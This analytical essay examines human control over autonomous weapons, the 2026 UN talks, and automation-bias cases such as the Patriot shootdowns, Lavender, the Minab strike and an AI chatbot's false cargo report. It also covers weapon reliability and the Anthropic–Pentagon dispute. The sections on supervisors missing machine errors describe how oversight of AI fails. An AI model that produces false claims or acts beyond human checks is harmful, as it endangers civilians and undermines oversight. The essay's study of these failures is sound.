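Suppose the enemy starts jamming five minutes into the planned mission. The operator loses contact with the drones, but they could keep searching for the remaining 25 minutes. One view is that the people who programmed and launched the drones have already exercised all the control needed.

There is a good case for this. The commander chose the area, the period and the type of target, and had the roads closed. Armies have long accepted that nobody can call back an artillery shell either. If the drones aborted whenever they lost contact, the enemy could defeat them with a jammer. By the table's figures, four jammed drones on the planned mission also cause far fewer wrongful strikes than four supervised drones covering a larger area, so someone who cares about civilians should prefer the tighter limits to the supervision.

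The case against calling this human control is that nobody has seen the target or can respond if something changes. An artillery crew fires at a place or object that somebody picked, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. The drones may search for another 25 minutes, during which a farmer might come back for a tracked bulldozer, the crew of an armoured vehicle might climb out and surrender, or the commander's own side might capture the vehicle. Those in charge could not meet their duty to call off the attack, because they would not find out in time and could not reach the drones if they did.

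How serious this is depends largely on how long the drones fly alone. In the planned mission, four civilian vehicles enter the area per hour on average. If they arrive at random, the probability that at least one enters within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−4*t*), which is about 81% for 25 minutes and 6% for one minute.

Programming a weapon before launch therefore gives people enough control when what they knew at launch is very likely to stay true until the weapon strikes. That is a reasonable assumption for a naval gun firing at an incoming missile far from other traffic, but not for a drone that searches for half an hour near people's homes. Certifying the drone's software beforehand would not solve the problem, because certification gives no information about who is in the area on the day the drone is used.

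Designers can also choose what happens when the link fails. The drone can fly home, destroy itself, finish an attack on a vehicle the operator has already marked, or search alone for two more minutes instead of 25. The 2012 version of the US directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft not select new targets by themselves if they lost communications. Each of these choices lets enemy jamming partly succeed, and an army that is losing drones to jamming will be tempted to drop such safeguards.

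### What states agreed in 2026

The same question divided the UN talks. A draft from November 2024 would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Delegates then had to work out what the phrase meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether people could exercise such control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target.

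The final expert report, which the group adopted by consensus in September 2026, does not settle this. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The wording in paragraph 36 is "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

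Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said the country understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate added that "control" should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase. On that reading, the four jammed drones could carry on. A week later, Russia's delegate went further, telling the United Nations meeting that states should decide for themselves what form control takes.

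The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC had urged states to keep those requirements. Human Rights Watch reports that the experts removed them from the final text in their last week of meetings, along with references to design and development and to ethics, after Russia and the United States insisted on changes. Dropping the predictability requirement also weakens the paragraph on control, because a commander can limit a weapon's effects in advance only by predicting what it will do. According to the chair, though, the measures for reducing risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances.

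The ICRC had wanted two limits that were missing even from the July draft. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which these would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The other would have restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, as earlier drafts had done.

In November the treaty's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service JURIST. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. But the conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The United States favoured voluntary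 norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account from Geneva, describes how supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another through the last night. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and by two in the morning on Saturday 21 November the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

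The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, as JURIST reported. Løvold thinks states serious about regulating these weapons will have to do it outside the convention. They could then agree on a stricter standard of control that neither Russia nor the United States could veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

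## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

Rules that keep a person in or on the loop are based on the assumption that someone who can veto a machine will stop its errors. The figure used in the example of the four drones, in which an operator stops half of the wrongful strikes, was only an illustration. The available evidence comes from accident inquiries, experiments and press reports, many of which rely on anonymous officials.

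### What a veto requires

To stop an error, a supervisor has to notice it and then be able to act. That takes time, information from outside the machine, training in how the machine fails, and authority to refuse.

Human supervisors don't have enough time to review targets properly when software produces them faster than people can check them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. One reviewing team working around the clock would have more than three days for each of the staff's targets and under half an hour for each of the AI system's.

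A supervisor who sees only the machine's conclusion and the data behind it has no independent information. If the data are wrong, the conclusion will still look well supported.

Training can make supervisors worse at catching errors if the machine is nearly always right in practice sessions, because they learn to agree with it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people wrongly agreed with automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one machine makes ten errors in 100 cases and its supervisor catches six, while a better machine makes one error in 100 and its supervisor, who is less alert, catches one error in five. Fewer errors get through with the better machine, 0.8 per 100 cases instead of four, but its supervisor catches only 0.2 per 100 cases instead of six.

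An officer's authority to reject any target may be only formal if the officer knows that the commander expects hundreds of approvals by morning.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alarm went off. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

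### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened:

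1. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio queries, had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The crew did not know about it.
2. As the Tornado descended towards its base, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.
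3. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. Its equipment for the encrypted code worked, but it did not have the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died instantly.

The soldiers had the authority to hold fire but lacked the training and information to judge when they should. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

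The software itself used the lack of an IFF reply to classify missiles, so the missing reply gave the crew less independent confirmation than it must have seemed to. Ramos may have had the same problem with his three matching reports.

The British board listed the crew's training as only one of several contributing factors. Another was the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

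Two days later, an American F-16 pilot got a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery (The Register, 2004).

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The software had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Accounts differ on whether a person approved the shot. According to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), the shootdown followed approval to fire. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready and that the system, which was in automatic mode, then fired by itself. If Scharre is right, nobody decided to shoot, so a more careful person could not have made that decision differently.

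John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, blamed the Army more than the crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that it had automated the system's controls without thinking enough about the job this left for people, and had then encouraged crews to trust the automation. Supervising a Patriot means watching for hours while nothing happens and then judging a rare event in seconds. People are bad at this, and Hawley thought supervision required more training than operating a simpler system by hand.

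Overriding the machine can be just as deadly. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and the crew rejected that, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on military automation bias, which tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and judge whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either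 extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated probability of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as well tested raised the probability by only 1.7 percentage points.

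These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they made mistakes. Someone who switched to a correct answer used the advice well.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin studied mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Except for the practice scores, the table covers the easier rounds.

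| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated probability of switching when the AI was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging supervisors because it covers only rounds in which the machine was wrong. In those rounds, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the machine into a mistake. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. That adjustment matters because the public's practice score was close to what guessing between two answers would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

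Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as widespread algorithm aversion, which is doubtful because their analysis seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept their answers in those rounds were not rejecting the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues describe restricting the analysis to rounds in which the AI disagreed, but it contains 516 rounds, close to the total expected without that restriction. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice.

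The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study cannot show this. They were also better at the task, had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The survey also took just 12 minutes, and the cadets were not in combat.

The best evidence from serving personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information.

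Shereshevsky reports that a study of officers found no automation bias, but cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. It tested whether people trust a machine more than a human source. Officers could trust the machine less than a human source and still miss most of its errors, particularly if they also accept too much from human colleagues. The officers in the study may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them.

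The Australian Army Research Centre had participants decide whether to use lethal force in realistic simulations, and found that people working with an AI system may not take its data into account at all. Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that military users will approve whatever a machine recommends. They provide much less evidence about how someone would review the two-hundredth target of a night shift after weeks in which the system has seemed reliable.

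### Lavender

The best-known account of human reviewers concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, drawing on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, reported that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's recommendations, even though about 10% were wrong. It also reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

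If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though this is not a count of people killed. Checking that the target was male would have caught few of those errors, since a man wrongly listed as a fighter would pass.

It is well established that Israel used Lavender to help produce targeting recommendations, but how people reviewed those recommendations is disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. An article on the Israeli military's use of AI in the legal journal *JUSTICE* states that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, but it also lists automation bias among the challenges.

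The principle is compatible with the allegation, because a commander can make a final decision in 20 seconds. But if commanders knew and accepted the error rate, automation bias is the wrong explanation for the resulting deaths. The officers would have been applying a policy that tolerated wrongful strikes, and more attentive officers under the same policy would have approved many of the same targets. Lavender would then have contributed mainly by supplying names faster than any human staff could.

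### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

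The United States had once classified the site as a naval facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American officials have told reporters that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the military's main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

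The role of AI is harder to establish because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

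According to a September report by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV that summarises American coverage, investigators found that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. If the investigators are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or the system had checked the intelligence.

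In July, three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". If so, people overrode a correct warning from the software, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one system while staff were looking at another, but only the full inquiry could settle that.

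Headlines differ on whether humans or AI were to blame for the deadly strike on an Iranian school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is stronger than the findings support, since the investigators also cited flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts.

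On the public evidence, AI was at most a contributing cause. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and a staff without AI could have used the same record to bomb the same building. The more plausible criticism of Maven is that it allowed a campaign so fast that checks fell behind. American doctrine includes target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but makes it optional. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone vetted the school. A slower campaign would have left more time for vetting, though several earlier, unhurried reviews had missed the error.

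### The Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, people caught the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo.

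All of this comes from four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately comment. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war", though the second claim is an opinion about what China would have done. Nobody has disclosed what the ship was carrying, what the analyst asked the chatbot, or how officials discovered the mistake.

If the sources are right, AI was a more direct cause here than in Minab, because the chatbot introduced the false claim. The analyst still put it into a report, and others passed it on. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody knows whether the analyst made any checks. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence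 officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

The officials found the mistake only after military planes had taken off. Organising a boarding takes hours, however, and many people see the plans, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute and one screen to work with.

### Heller's objection

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller complains that critics compare machines with an idealised human. He cites decades of psychological research on how biases, negative emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions in danger. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. This is nearly the opposite of the lesson these cases may suggest, that machines need better supervision.

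A weapon that makes mistakes may still be better than the soldiers it replaces, and adding a supervisor may make the weapon perform worse if that person disregards correct information, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The fair test is to compare the error rates of the machine alone, people alone and the two together on the same task. The experiments on automation bias do not make this comparison, because the researchers chose how often the AI was right.

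But people would still make mistakes if the supervisor were removed. Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", so the main human check would come before the weapon is used. The certifiers would have biases and deadlines too. In the Tornado case, people had approved overly broad classification criteria well before any crew was under pressure, and the Minab record was wrong for years. Machines may come to outperform soldiers, as Heller predicts, but that depends on technical progress, which his psychological evidence cannot establish.

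### Helping supervisors catch more

The most dependable remedies reduce the number of errors that reach the supervisor, so they do not rely on a soldier noticing the mistake. After the Tornado shootdown, the British board and the air commander who reviewed its report recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and closer coordination of airspace. If the crew had known that their IFF had failed, they could have followed the procedures for that failure.

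Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check target lists against public sources such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. According to Keating, Palantir changed Maven after Minab so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published evidence that the change works. If CNN's sources are right about the ignored warnings, more warnings will help only if a strike cannot go ahead until someone resolves them.

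The evidence that explanations help supervisors is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made officers as willing to act on the AI's information as on a human's, and the researchers think it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. This helps when the AI is right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation could do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

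One such design has people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this in every round, which may be one reason the cadets resisted bad advice so well. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show how much recording a judgement first helped.

The West Point result supports training, subject to the reservations about that comparison. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training with changes to design and organisational procedures. Training officers to question a system is unlikely to help much if the army then praises them for the number of targets they approve.

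Limiting the number of targets would give reviewers more time. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have suggested allowing AI-assisted strikes that harm civilians only when the target is high-value, or presuming such strikes illegal if they exceed a fixed level of civilian harm. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. Nobody has tested either rule in practice.

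Armies could also measure how well their supervisors catch mistakes. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A targeting centre could do the same in exercises by adding schools with outdated records to the target list and counting how many the reviewers reject. It would also have to count the valid targets they reject.

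## How reliable a weapon must be and how reliability is measured

How much supervision a weapon needs depends partly on its reliability, the probability that it does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time. A supervisor who misses half of a weapon's mistakes may be good enough if the weapon makes one mistake a year, but not if it makes one an hour.

A reliability figure can mislead if it leaves out any part of that definition. The task might be to hit a vehicle that a pilot has chosen, or to choose the vehicle as well. The conditions matter because software trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

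Reliability also depends on how long a weapon operates. Suppose that a loitering munition attacks something it shouldn't once in every 1,000 hours of searching, on average, and that these errors occur at random. Its reliability over a 2.5-hour flight is 99.75%. Over 1,000 such flights, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 2.5 and the probability of at least one is about 92%, so a manufacturer could correctly quote the 99.75% and a critic the 92%.

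### Why "95% accurate" means little alone

Suppose a weapon's camera passes over 10,000 objects. Of these, 100 are military vehicles and the other 9,900 are cars, tractors and civilian trucks. The software detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It therefore flags 95 real targets and 198 other objects, so only 32% of the 293 flagged objects are real targets. If the weapon attacked everything it flagged, about two attacks in three would be on the wrong object.

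The same software classifies 98% of all the objects correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly, because 99% of the objects are not targets.

In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged objects that are real targets is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and changes the other two numbers.

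| Real targets among 10,000 objects | False-alarm rate | Real targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 or 10 | about 10 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

When targets are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise the 32% only to 34%. The mix of objects matters just as much. Software that would be reckless to use on a road full of civilian traffic may do well against an armoured column, but its performance falls during a battle as the real targets are destroyed or driven off. A single accuracy figure is of little use to a commander unless the developer also says what the test images contained.

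### Missed targets and false attacks

Suppose designers raise the confidence threshold to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, and the detection rate falls from 95% to 70% as a result. The software would flag about 10 civilian vehicles instead of 198, and would miss 30 military vehicles instead of 5.

These two errors harm different people. The 25 extra military vehicles that survive may be used to kill soldiers on the weapon's own side, while most of the people in wrongly flagged vehicles are civilians. The army that sets the threshold therefore has a reason to set it low. With a ship's gun, both errors can harm the weapon's own side. A missile that the gun fails to stop can kill the whole crew, and a false attack can kill friendly airmen, as happened when a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003.

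The probability threshold for attacking depends on how bad a false attack is compared with letting a real target go. If a false attack is nine times as bad, the weapon should attack only when the probability that the target is real is above 90%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Engineers can't find this ratio by testing, because it is a judgement about what lives are worth and how much the target matters. Applying the threshold also requires calibrated confidence scores, meaning that about 90% of objects scored at 90% are real targets.

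### How much harm one failure can do

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) treats risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences. Scharre measures the consequences by damage potential, the damage a malfunctioning weapon could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. Damage potential depends on the size of the warhead, the type of target, the surroundings, how much ammunition the weapon carries, how far and fast it operates, and how long people take to intervene.

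Scharre illustrates this with weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to attack radars. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a particular radar that a person has chosen. If its software is faulty, it can hit a wrong object only if one is in its narrow field of view, and the crew can then stop firing more missiles. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more chances to find a wrong target, though it can still hit only one. Scharre also imagines a reusable drone that carries several missiles and chooses which radars to attack. It might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and, if it malfunctioned, could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, that person could stop it after the first mistake.

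A weapon that fails less often can be more dangerous if each failure does more harm. Suppose that a drone with a human approver fails once in 200 missions and hits one wrong target each time, while a drone without one fails once in 1,000 missions and fires all eight of its missiles at wrong targets. Over 1,000 missions, the supervised drone hits five wrong targets and the unsupervised one hits eight. The example assumes that the approver notices the first mistake, but approvers sometimes do not.

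Scharre worries most that a whole fleet could fail together. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. He thinks people are safer in this respect because they make different mistakes, and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at once. Armies can reduce this advantage, however. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had all learned to trust the system and relied on the same overly broad criteria for classifying missiles.

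### Hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known performance figures from the war are still those from CSIS, which put drone success rates at 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation and 10 to 20% without it. According to CSIS, people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. These people know the drones well, but some also sell them. CSIS also says that units can often destroy a target with one or two drones that have autonomous navigation, instead of eight or nine without it.

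The Fourth Law makes a similar claim for its own guidance module, the TFL-1, which it says makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target (Defense One, 2026). That can be true only where the starting hit rate is 25% or lower. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, so the claim could hold for an ordinary pilot but not for the highly skilled pilots who already hit 30 to 50% of the time.

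The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, found that the Russian and Ukrainian armies struggled to use machine-learning drones effectively in 2024 and early 2025, according to National Security Journal. Russia's Lancet-3 performed inconsistently, and developers turned to drones guided by fibre-optic cable. ISW's paper *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine learning as easier to add to drones for narrow tasks such as terminal guidance and locking on to a target.

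A source quoted in National Security Journal would rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI. If each standard drone hits 15% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three will hit 39% of the time. So the preference makes sense only if the AI drone hits much less often than CSIS's interviewees believe. The source and the interviewees may have been talking about different models and different months, and these drones change quickly.

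None of these figures measures whether the drone attacked the right target. In the systems CSIS describes, the pilot confirms the target before the software takes over, so if the pilot mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the drone hits it, the strike counts as a hit. One Ukrainian guidance kit, ZIR, can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. Soldiers often drive civilian cars near the front, but recognising a car doesn't establish whether soldiers or civilians are inside.

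If software also chooses the target, a higher hit rate can do more harm. Suppose a drone attacks each of the 293 objects flagged in the earlier example. With a hit rate of 15%, the drones hit about 14 military vehicles and 30 other objects. With 75%, they hit about 71 military vehicles and 149 other objects.

For drones that find their own targets, the useful measure of reliability is the share of attacks that were on lawful targets. This measure will matter more as drones take over the search. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the chief executive of The Fourth Law, expects that a soldier will eventually press a button in a phone app and the drone will find the target, bomb it and assess the damage, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can already find, select and strike targets without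 an operator. To measure the share of lawful attacks, somebody would have to inspect what each drone hit, often behind enemy lines, and neither army has much reason to publish the result.

### Anthropic's claim to the Pentagon

In February 2026 an argument about reliability became a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used "fully autonomous" to describe weapons that select and engage targets with no person in the loop. His definition is close to the standard one for an autonomous weapon, and a weapon can meet it without being fully autonomous in the stronger sense.

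Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. His objection was that today's frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. With its unstated first step added, the argument runs as follows:

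1. If nobody checks a weapon's targets, the safety of troops and civilians depends on the AI.
2. Frontier AI is not reliable enough for this, and without oversight it cannot exercise the judgement of trained soldiers.
3. The guardrails that such weapons need do not exist yet.
4. Anthropic should not knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops and civilians.
5. Therefore Anthropic should not supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons today.

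Amodei gave neither an error rate for Claude nor an acceptable one, so "enough" had no definite meaning. But he treated the problem as one that research might solve, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work on it together.

The Pentagon's public answer hardly touched on reliability. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* that Emil Michael, an undersecretary, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. The department had also said publicly that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions. If so, Anthropic's condition would have restricted it little at the time. But the Pentagon had a reasonable concern, since an army may not want a supplier's opinion of a model to determine which lawful operations it can carry out. Anthropic's counterargument is that a developer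 may know better than its customer how a model fails.

Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and officials ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree. The case is about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so even a final ruling is unlikely to settle whether Claude could choose targets reliably.

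### Are language models reliable enough?

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, reached a similar conclusion to Amodei's in the same month. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (Cummings, 2026) calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. She argues that it makes things up, reasons badly about space and the physical world, cannot do mathematics reliably, and cannot check whether it has carried out a task correctly. It is also non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs.

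Some of her evidence is out of date or concerns a different kind of model. Just after discussing GPT-4, she writes that generative AI achieves at best 53% accuracy in spatial reasoning, but the study she cites tested models that generate images from text. Her evidence that GPT-4 struggles to plan routes on a grid comes from 2024, and several generations of models have replaced GPT-4 since then. Neither result is a good guide to how a current model would perform. The objection about mathematics is the most outdated, because in 2026 language models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

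Her data on self-driving cars concern computer vision, which is closer to what drones use. In half of the Californian crashes from 2023 that she examined, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, apparently after the car had braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. The share of such crashes for human drivers is about 30%. This suggests false alarms are a serious problem for these cars, but the figure is a share of crashes, not a rate per kilometre, so it doesn't measure how often the software detects obstacles that aren't there. Some of the cars may also have braked for good reasons that the driver behind missed.

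Non-determinism makes a weapon harder to predict, but removing it would not make the weapon reliable. A deterministic network that misclassifies an image of a tractor as a tank will do so every time it receives that image.

The broadest evidence on recent models comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who tested 15 of them as agents on two sets of tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They divide reliability into four parts, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

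- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still works when a tool fails or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks its constraints, and how much harm this does.

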